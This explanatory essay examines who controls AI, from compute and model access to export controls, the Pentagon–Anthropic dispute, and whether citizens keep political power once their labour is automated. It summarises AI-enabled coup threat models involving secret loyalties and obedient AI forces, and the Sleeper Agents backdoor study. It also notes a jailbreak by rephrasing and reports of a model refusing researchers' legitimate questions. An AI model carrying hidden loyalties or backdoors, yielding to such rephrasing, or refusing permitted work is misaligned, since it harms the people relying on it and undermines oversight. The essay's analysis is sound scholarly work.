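Someone can control an AI system without owning it. Anthropic trains the Claude models but runs them largely on other companies' computers. In June 2026, an order from the US commerce secretary took two Claude models offline for nearly three weeks. "Control of AI" can mean several things, some of which depend on wealth much more than others.

### Five kinds of control

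| What someone controls | What it lets them do | Who mostly held it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Limit who can train or run large models | Chip suppliers such as Nvidia and TSMC, and owners of data centres such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| A model's parameters | Run, copy or retrain the model | Its developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight |
| Access | Decide who may use the model | Developers and cloud platforms, subject to government orders |
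| Behaviour | Decide what the model will do and what it will refuse | Developers, through training and terms of use |
| Use inside government | Direct the model's work for the state | Ministries, agencies and armed forces |

Compute is the most expensive of these, and even a leading developer like Anthropic rents much of what it uses. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for compute and infrastructure at $417 billion. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) puts its total computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. Google and Amazon develop their own models, and SpaceX, which rents computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, owns Musk's xAI.

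A developer can control how customers use its model through terms of use, which they can read and negotiate, or through training, which changes how the model responds. Control through training is harder to see from outside, because a customer may learn that the model refuses a task only by asking it to do that task.

### Needing fewer people

Rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to carry out an order. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check on rulers by doing those people's work. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside an AI developer could train a model to have a secret loyalty, which would then be present in every army or ministry that used the model. A small group could also keep exclusive access to models far better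 than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning or breaking into computers.

Suppose an illegal seizure of power needs 100 officers to obey, and each is 95 percent likely to do so, independently of the others. The chance that all obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace 90 of the officers, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. Real officers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, and some coups succeed because everyone expects them to. Even so, replacing officers with obedient AI systems reduces the number of people whose refusal could stop the seizure.

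Copies of one model would probably all obey an order or all refuse it. If its developer had trained it to refuse illegal orders, an AI army might protect a constitution better than a human army, in which some soldiers always go along, but an AI army trained simply to obey would offer no protection. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to inspect the models for secret loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most powerful ones.

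There is some evidence that a hidden loyalty could survive ordinary safety checks. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Staying loyal to one person through a confused political crisis would be much harder than reacting to a date, and nobody has shown that a model can do it. No government in 2026 could replace most of its soldiers or officials with AI, so the argument is about future systems.

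Political power based on control of advanced AI might require less money than older kinds did. The rulers Tilly described needed lenders because they had to pay armies. A ruler with a cheap and obedient AI workforce would spend less on wages, and so would have less reason to share power with people who could provide the money.

### Moving knowledge to the centre

Governments also share power because they don't know enough to decide everything themselves. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people, much of which they could not put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether this will remain true. They use the property-rights theory of the firm, in which owning an asset matters because contracts cannot cover everything. If two parties fall out over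 something their contract does not mention, the owner keeps the asset, so owners have more reason to work to make it valuable.

The paper's simplest model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Each manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes. A little more effort adds value v when she works with headquarters and only her own café. If she owned the café but worked alone, the same effort would add αv, where α is between 0 and 1. If headquarters owned both cafés and coordinated them, the same effort would add λv, where λ is at least 1.

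Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. The manager's reward for extra effort then includes λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her own. The rest of her reward is the same in both cases. Multiplying by 6/v shows that central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

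λ > 1 + 3α.

Ownership never weakens headquarters' incentive, so central ownership is better overall whenever this condition holds, and it can be better even when the condition fails. If α is 0.5, coordination has to make the manager's effort at least 2.5 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better.

Hayek's objection applies when only a café's manager has the local knowledge needed to run it and she cannot pass it on. Headquarters then cannot do anything with the second café unless its manager cooperates. If headquarters reaches a deal with only one manager, owning both cafés therefore brings no gain from coordination, and local ownership is better. But if AI can extract what the manager knows from sales records, sensors and transcripts, headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the café, and the condition above applies again.

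Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. If it can handle only K of its N branches, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With eleven branches and α at 0.5, a headquarters that can handle two branches needs λ above 8.8. If AI lets it handle all eleven, λ only has to exceed 1.6.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers there chose what each store stocked. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third. All this happened before modern AI, and other changes, such as cheaper transport, also favoured large chains.

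Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider several reasons why decisions might stay local. People still read faces and handle objects better than machines, and they often judge rare cases better because AI has little data to learn from. A drone in combat may have to react before a distant computer can reply, so even an economy run entirely by AI would leave some decisions to local systems. AI can also give branches the knowledge held at headquarters, which lets them make more decisions themselves. Competition law, privacy law and professional licensing limit central control, and many people want a human judge or doctor even if a machine could do the job. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these reasons to weaken as AI improves, though they think turbulent periods could favour local decisions for a while.

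The argument also applies to politics. A provincial governor has influence in the capital partly because she knows which businesses can pay more tax and which officials take bribes. She loses some of that influence if the finance ministry can work this out from bank records. But the parties in the model choose whatever arrangement makes them jointly richest, while a ruler may centralise power even when it makes the country poorer. People who know that the central government is monitoring them can also falsify what they report, and more computing power would not obviously solve this problem.

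### Denying access

A developer could also gain power by refusing to supply its models, which Carvalho compares to a strike. If a few companies come to control much of the world's cognitive labour, they could withdraw it from a whole country or cut off individual firms they dislike. The strength of this threat depends on how long the customer would take to find a substitute. Suppose a ministry gets $10 million of value a day from a model and needs 30 days to move to one that is 90 percent as good. Losing the model would cost it $300 million during the move but only $1 million a day afterwards.

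AI developers have already restricted other companies' access to their models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice, because OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf had to find other suppliers quickly, and Anthropic restored its access after a different company bought it. This was a commercial dispute, and there is no comparable case of an American developer cutting off a country to change its policy.

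The most important denial of access in 2026 came from the government. On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get an export licence before letting any foreign person use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company took both models offline. According to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), media reports traced the order to researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to reveal software weaknesses by rephrasing a question. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells competing models. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said that other companies' models could find them too.

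The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal. Critics of the shutdown had argued that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. The government prevailed over Anthropic in the short term, because Anthropic obeyed at once and got its models back only with the government's approval. Other developers seem to have noticed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 later that month, it limited the model to a few trusted partners at the government's request, though it objected to this becoming normal.

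Developers and the government have since shared control over who can use AI's strongest hacking abilities. In April, Anthropic had chosen on its own to offer Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. After the June dispute, it restored access to Mythos 5 only for vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would also limit access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

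These restrictions probably make criminal attacks less likely, but they also give a few companies and agencies an advantage that nobody else can buy. This is close to the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Requiring both a company and a government to approve each user offers some protection, unless the two want the same thing.

### Whether this power needs wealth

For several years AI developers gained influence while losing a lot of money. Anthropic began supplying models for the American government's classified networks in June 2024. Its operating loss was $2.98 billion that year and $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In 2025 it spent about $2.76 for every dollar it earned.

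By 2026 Anthropic was no longer a good example of a company burning cash. Its operating loss in the first half of the year was $693 million, about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reported a small operating profit in the second quarter, while OpenAI's losses deepened. Anthropic also reported an $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year, mostly because of accounting rules. Investors had bought notes convertible into shares, and as the company's value rose, Anthropic had to record the rising value of those shares as a loss. For example, a $1 billion note that converts into shares now worth $5 billion produces a $4 billion loss without using any cash.

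The owners of AI developers can be extremely rich even while the companies lose money. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. By the end of its first day of trading, 19 November, it was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10 percent, which was worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. The founders' shares gained value as their influence grew, so the company's early losses are not an example of power without wealth.

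Anthropic's influence also depends on those expectations lasting. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and it raised about $105 billion more by selling shares in November. Together, these would cover about a quarter of its computing commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. If investors decided that cheap imitation would destroy its profits, Anthropic might soon be unable to pay for the computers that keep its models ahead.

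Control inside the company depends much less on wealth. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Zuckerberg has to keep enough of his Meta shares to hold his voting majority, but the Class F share's voting power does not depend on the number or value of the founders' ordinary shares.

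A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so the founders' votes do not give them full control. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and the trust's shares carry no claim on profits. The trustees have a large say in a trillion-dollar company without needing any wealth of their own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company in practice until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that.

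Government officials are a clearer example of power over AI without wealth. The commerce secretary's authority to stop Anthropic's exports came from his office and did not depend on his wealth. This power is less secure in one respect, because he loses it when he leaves office.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who decides how the government can use an AI model. In February Anthropic refused Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally uses for firms with links to foreign adversaries.

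Anthropic said Hegseth had implied that the label barred anyone who did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so a ban that broad could have cut Anthropic off from the compute it needs. Anthropic argued that the label could legally apply only to the use of Claude within military contracts, and the Pentagon never put the broader ban into effect.

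The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of both. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge found that the Pentagon had broken that law and had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in this case covers risks from "any person", while the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. It also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's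 public statements.

The court's reasoning shows how much a developer controls even after it hands over a model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude once it was in use, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that if Claude refused a lawful order during a military operation, lives could be lost. Davidson and colleagues have the opposite worry, that AI soldiers would obey unlawful orders, but both concerns are about the power held by whoever trains the model.

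The Pentagon also said in June that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Claude since the dispute began, though it had an obvious interest in looking independent. If the figure is right, a large government can replace most of its use of a developer's models within months, so the developer's threat to withdraw them loses much of its force, at least while competitors can offer something similar.

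In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the Pentagon had won on whether it could exclude Anthropic but had not made Anthropic remove its limits.

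Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. Even so, its valuation rose from almost $1 trillion in June to about $1.5 trillion at the November share sale. Anthropic had enough other customers that it could afford to refuse a government, so in this case wealth helped it keep control over its model.

The state had stronger measures available. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, although it is unclear whether this could force a developer to retrain a model. A government willing to ignore the courts could seize the computers and model parameters, but some of the people it needed to run them might refuse.

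### Competitors and employees

Competition limits what any one developer can demand, as the Pentagon's move to other suppliers suggests. Open-weight models limit it further, because nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded, and these models are only months behind the best proprietary ones. But a government that a developer had turned down could also download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing. Spreading AI widely therefore weakens companies' control over how AI behaves without necessarily protecting people from the state.

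Employees can restrain their employers as long as the employers need them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company would have been worth little without its staff. Employees do not always use this power against executives, since OpenAI's staff used it to restore one. They would have less of it if AI could do their work.

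In 2026 employees of AI companies also signed a letter about pacing, which means slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Their employers have made only limited promises so far. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. Amodei seemed to go further on the day of the listing, when he said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions are hard to reconcile. Competition makes it harder for a developer to abuse its power, but also makes it harder for the developer to stop development when its employees or chief executive think it should.

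### Voluntary promises and binding law

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI, the Associated Press reported. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. This is weak evidence that the companies prevailed over the state, because OpenAI had asked for mandatory national regulation three weeks earlier and the president seems to have preferred a voluntary agreement. Anthropic also signed the accord four days after losing to his administration in court.

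The day after the signing, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation could end without any penalty, but it makes the accord look less like a government promise to leave the companies alone.

Voters may have affected the companies more than either of these. The Korea Times suggests that AI helped Democrats sceptical of data centres win heavily in the November midterm elections. Politicians can restrict data centres through planning rules, electricity prices and taxes, and even a developer with excellent models needs data centres to run them.

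The European Union has legally binding rules for general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. Based on its annualized revenue from the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion, which is still small for a company worth more than $1.5 trillion.

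The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. That would hurt the developer much more than a fine, but European businesses would also lose the model, and the Commission would find the order harder to give the more those businesses relied on it.

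## Whether citizens can keep power when their labour is not needed

Most people own too little to influence a government with money, and they have no say in how a company trains its AI models. Their political power comes mainly from their votes and from doing work that employers, armies and tax collectors rely on. If machines did that work, a government could still tax the machines' owners and pay everyone a comfortable income. Citizens might then be richer, but they would have little except their votes to protect the payments. How well their votes would protect the payments depends partly on why citizens have the vote.

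### Democracy as a concession

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites concede democracy under pressure. A rich elite rules at first and wants to keep power, because a majority with votes would tax it. But citizens can threaten disorder or revolution. The elite can respond by repressing them, promising them better treatment or letting them vote. It lets them vote when repression would be too damaging to the elite and citizens wouldn't believe its promises.

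Citizens have reason to doubt an elite's promise to share income if they can threaten revolution only some of the time. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) notes that revolution is most tempting at times such as recessions, when people have less to lose. Suppose citizens can seriously threaten the elite in one year out of five, and the elite promises them 16 units of income every year. The elite has a reason to pay only in the year it is threatened, so the promise is worth an average of about 3.2 units a year. With the vote, citizens could tax the elite every year. Acemoglu and Robinson also suggest that concessions short of full democracy look like weakness and invite more radical demands, which pushes the elite towards either repression or full democracy.

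Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits this account fairly well. In 1830 and 1831 farm labourers rioted across southern England and broke the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform. The Act gave the vote to many middle-class men, but not to the labourers. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue instead that much of the elite wanted such reforms, because politicians with more voters to please would spend money on things like clean water rather than on favours for a few. If they are right, workers' threats did less to bring about democracy, and automation would do less to undermine it.

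### How automation changes the bargain

In a hypothetical country with an income of 100 a year, owners receive 40 and workers 60. Ruling without elections would cost the owners 5 for police and soldiers and another 20 from strikes and sabotage. In a democracy, voters would tax the owners' income at 40 percent. Automation then triples the country's income, workers' part of it falls to 15, and machines do most of the policing.

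| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' income | 40 | 285 |
| Cost of police and soldiers | 5 | 3 |
| Cost of strikes and sabotage | 20 | 6 |
| Total cost of repression | 25 | 9 |
| Cost of democracy at a 40 percent tax | 16 | 114 |
| Highest tax at which democracy is cheaper | 62.5% | 3% |

Repression costs the owners less because strikes by the few remaining workers do little damage, while democracy costs them more because they have far more income to tax. The last row shows the cost of repression as a share of the owners' income. This share falls so far that the owners would resist even a very modest tax.

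The example assumes that owners care equally about every unit of income. After paying a 40 percent tax they would still keep 171, about seven times the 24 they kept in the old democracy, and many might prefer that to living in a police state. Repression could also be dangerous for them, because whoever commanded the machines could take their property too. If they saw a 20 percent chance of losing everything this way, the expected cost of repression would rise by 57, and they would accept a tax of up to about 23 percent.

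Automation could also make citizens more willing to revolt. People without jobs have more time to protest and lose no wages by doing so. A basic income would partly reverse this if the government could stop paying anyone who protested.

Carvalho applies Acemoglu and Robinson's account to AI and describes an extreme case in which elites no longer need workers and can suppress unrest cheaply. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after protests and that the technology reduced later unrest. He also imagines rich families who stop using the market. A family that owns a car factory might convert it to make robots that do the family's housework and grow its food. The family would no longer sell cars or pay staff, so the government would lose the taxes it collected on the factory's profits, wages and sales.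 The government could tax the factory and the land instead, but only if it were still strong enough to make the family pay.

### Why states look after people

Rudolf Laine's 2024 essay, now part of *The Intelligence Curse*, a series he wrote with Luke Drago, gives three reasons why states have treated people better over the last few centuries: liberal ideas spread, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and states with free and educated populations outcompeted other states. AI should make societies richer, and its effect on ideas is hard to predict. But it would remove much of the competitive advantage of having a free and educated population, since a government trying to outdo its rivals might gain more from a data centre than from a school.

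Talented people would lose bargaining power as well. Rich investors now struggle to hire them because they are scarce, often hard to recognise, and may not want the job. With AI, investors could copy a capable researcher as often as they liked. Laine therefore expects money to buy results more easily than ever, and people who start without money to find it much harder to gain power. He also doubts that governments would equalise wealth, citing Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which traces large past reductions in inequality to wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues.

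Laine and Drago named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, in which a government funded by oil neglects its people because it does not depend on their work. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive, and governments to spread that AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions while workers still have bargaining power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even the owners of capital, who end up with most of the power in Laine's account, could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot operate without people, who may refuse cruel orders or leave bad employers. Competition could gradually remove that dependence on people. A company that keeps human managers may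 lose customers to one that does not, and a government with human officials may fall behind its rivals. Automated companies could then lobby for laws that suit them and fund media that defend those laws.

These arguments explain why incentives would change, but they do not establish how quickly a state would abandon people it no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on competition being stronger than attempts to limit it. Governments sometimes limit competition successfully. Rich countries, for example, ban child labour even though it could cut some employers' costs.

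### Oil states

An oil field can produce enormous income with few workers, so oil states are the closest thing to a test of the intelligence curse. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for stronger security forces, and their economies create fewer of the industrial and service jobs in which people learn to organise.

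Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in 2011. Comparing countries can mislead if, for example, weak governments tend to be authoritarian and also fail to develop industries other than oil and mining. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that they generally did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only from about the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Before that, foreign companies had kept most of the profits.

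If Andersen and Ross are right, much depends on who receives the income from AI. A government that owned the AI systems would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. A government that taxed private AI companies would still depend on taxpayers, but they would be a few companies instead of millions of workers. Carvalho expects those companies to gain a say in how the government spends the money.

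The Gulf monarchies show that citizens can have a good income for decades with little political power. In 2011, as protests brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and pay, but offered no elected national parliament. When oil revenue fell in 2020, the Saudi government tripled its sales tax to 15 percent and stopped a cost-of-living allowance for state employees. Kuwait had the Gulf's strongest elected parliament until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis still had free health care and state jobs, but they had lost the parliament that was their main means of defending those benefits.

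Norway has fared much better. It was already a stable democracy with competent officials when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. The government taxes oil profits heavily and puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. It aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value each year, which pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the budget. Taxes on ordinary Norwegians pay for much of the rest, so their government still needs them to work. Norway is therefore good evidence that a strong democracy can survive sudden wealth, but much weaker evidence that one could survive without needing its people's labour.

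### Whether votes are enough

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think citizens' prospects may be better than pessimists expect. Almost every rich country already makes large payments to people whose labour earns little, such as pensioners and disabled people, and Trammell and Ho see no reason why this could not continue indefinitely. If one rich person refuses to pay tax, courts funded by the other taxpayers force him to, and each of the others keeps paying because the same would happen to anyone who stopped. Some business owners might also support the payments because, as in Saint-Paul's model, a basic income would give them customers.

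There is good evidence that votes affect social spending even when a group's bargaining power as workers stays the same. American states gave women the vote at different times, and Grant Miller found in 2008 that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent afterwards, as politicians put more money into public health. In Brazil, voting machines that displayed candidates' pictures helped many people who could barely read cast valid votes. Thomas Fujiwara found in 2015 that state governments then spent more on health care and that poorer mothers had healthier babies. Governments have found it easier to neglect people without votes. When Congress cut welfare in 1996, it barred most legal immigrants who were not yet citizens from food stamps, though it later restored some of this aid.

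People have not always had political power even when their labour was needed. Planters in the American South needed Black workers before and after emancipation but still kept them out of politics. Labour gives people leverage only when they can withhold it, and the planters made refusing to work extremely dangerous.

Votes can protect people who cannot strike, as long as the government obeys election results. But pensioners and people who cannot work have always been a minority, and the governments that support them have also needed everyone else's labour, including that of soldiers and nurses, and the taxes they pay. No democracy has yet had a population that was mostly unnecessary to production and defence. Carvalho discusses Erik Brynjolfsson's idea of a "Digital Athens", in which machines do the work that slaves did in the ancient city. Athens still needed its poorer citizens to row the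 warships on which its power depended, so it is a poor precedent. If AI also replaced soldiers and officials, a leader who wanted to ignore an election would have fewer people to persuade.

### From charity to kill switches

Trammell and Ho arrange proposals for sharing the gains from AI according to how much control each gives citizens over capital. They do not address how much money the state would raise.

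| Proposal | What citizens could do if companies ignored their interests |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Ask donors for help |
| Basic income | Vote for new taxes or regulations |
| State wealth fund | Also press the government to use its votes as a shareholder |
| Personal capital holdings | Also vote their own shares |
| Holdings with kill switches | Also shut down the equipment they own |

Philanthropy would give citizens income without changing the link between wealth and power. In May 2026 OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities cope with disruption from AI, Axios reported. That is about 75 cents per American. Even much larger gifts would last only as long as donors wanted to give them. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

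A basic income separates people's living standards from their wages, but the payments depend on votes and tax law. A new government could reduce them, and companies could move to countries with lower taxes. People could use some of the money to buy capital. Someone who received $20,000 a year, saved a tenth of it and earned a 10 percent return would have about $115,000 after 20 years, which would bring in more than half as much as the basic income. Trammell and Ho suggest that the state might still provide capital directly because many people would save too little, trusting the next payment, and because small investors cannot buy into many private companies. Wide ownership might also protect everyone, including people who would rather spend the money, from a few owners with too much power.

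A state wealth fund makes the public a shareholder. It keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, and its votes give the government influence inside the company. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an unusually ambitious version in June 2026. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would have to give the fund half their stock. Sanders expected the fund to hold nearly $7 trillion and pay each American more than $1,000 a year through a 5 percent dividend. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares.

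The fund could own half of a company's stock and still have less than half the votes. If Meta had to double its number of shares and give the new ones to the fund, with one vote each, the fund would have 31 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg would still have 42 percent, while owning less than 7 percent of the company. Anthropic's founders could outvote the fund with their special share unless the law overrode it. Norway's fund has already been outvoted as a small shareholder. In 2025 it opposed a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to about $1 trillion, which Tesla's shareholders approved by a large majority.

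The main danger of a fund with real control is that it would put economic and political power in the same hands. A president whose allies ran the Sanders commission could use its votes against critics or competitors. The payments would also depend on AI companies staying valuable. If competition cut their profits and dividends by 80 percent, the $1,000 payment would drop to $200.

Citizens can also lose part of a fund's income without losing the fund. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil money since 1982. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no right to a payment the legislature had not approved. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has continued to pay less than the old formula would give.

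Giving citizens their own capital addresses the link between ownership and power more directly, because to undo it a government would have to take shares from millions of people instead of changing one budget. The American government already does this on a small scale, putting $1,000 into an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. At a 7 percent return, this would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which is far too little to live on.

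Ordinary people have often not kept such holdings. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s. Many people sold them cheaply or put them into funds that failed, while company managers and businessmen built up large stakes. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people would still find it hard to organise. Meta's outside shareholders have far more money at stake than most citizens would, but they have failed to change how the company is run.

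Trammell and Ho's most extreme proposal would let people physically switch off the equipment they own. As in a strike, citizens could again stop production by refusing to cooperate. Trammell and Ho present the proposal mainly to show how far control could go, and acknowledge the immense risk of adding destruction mechanisms to critical infrastructure. Hackers could attack the switches, and a government could threaten people who used them.

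A kill switch would also be less effective in a rapidly growing economy. If citizens switched off a tenth of all capital and the rest doubled every year, owners would make up the loss in about eight weeks. At today's more usual growth rate of 3 percent a year, it would take about three and a half years. Citizens would therefore need switches on things that owners could not quickly replace, such as power lines or chip factories.

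### Keeping something to withhold

Another approach is to keep human labour in demand. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, warn of a cycle in which inequality weakens democracy and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality. They want governments to fund AI that helps workers instead of replacing them, support unions, and stop taxing employment more heavily than machines. These policies would preserve workers' leverage, unlike most plans for a basic income.

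Workers have already used strikes to slow automation. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes how American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment in 2024, though not the total ban they wanted. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after nearly five months on strike. Both groups could bargain because their employers still needed them. Such agreements would be hard to keep if other ports or studios could do the same work without staff, so they may be most useful for delaying automation.

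People might also bargain over the information that AI developers use. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that because information is so easy to copy, most of its value goes to companies with the computers and customers to exploit it. The paper proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users let trusted organisations negotiate for them. These organisations could demand payment, reports on how developers use the information, and limits on what the resulting models may do.

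Suppose an AI developer needs articles from any six of ten similar publishers. It can ignore one publisher that refuses, but if five refuse together, it can't get the articles it needs. Competition law may treat an agreement to refuse as an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create clear exemptions. They doubt that regulation alone would work, given AI companies' political influence. Open-weight models would not solve the problem either if the best models remained proprietary or if only rich companies could afford to run the open ones.

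Collective action over data has so far brought more money than control. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The settlement gave them no say in how the company uses its models, and the judge had already ruled that the company could lawfully train its models on books it had bought. Developers also have most of the older material they need, and they increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers. People with new and specialised information have the best chance to bargain successfully, but most citizens have no such information.

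### Limiting what wealth can control

Carvalho would try to stop economic power from turning into political power. Competition authorities usually look at a company's share of one market, but he wants them to measure how much of the whole economy one person controls. In his example, an investor buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor then controls companies worth $300 billion in total but has a claim to only about 30 percent of their profits. If the companies were in different industries, ordinary measures of market share might not show this concentration of control.

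Stronger competition policy would weaken owners without restoring workers' leverage. Carvalho accepts this, and says elites could stop depending on workers even in a perfectly competitive AI market. He also expects AI companies to lobby hard against new rules, so citizens might need help from a rival part of the elite.

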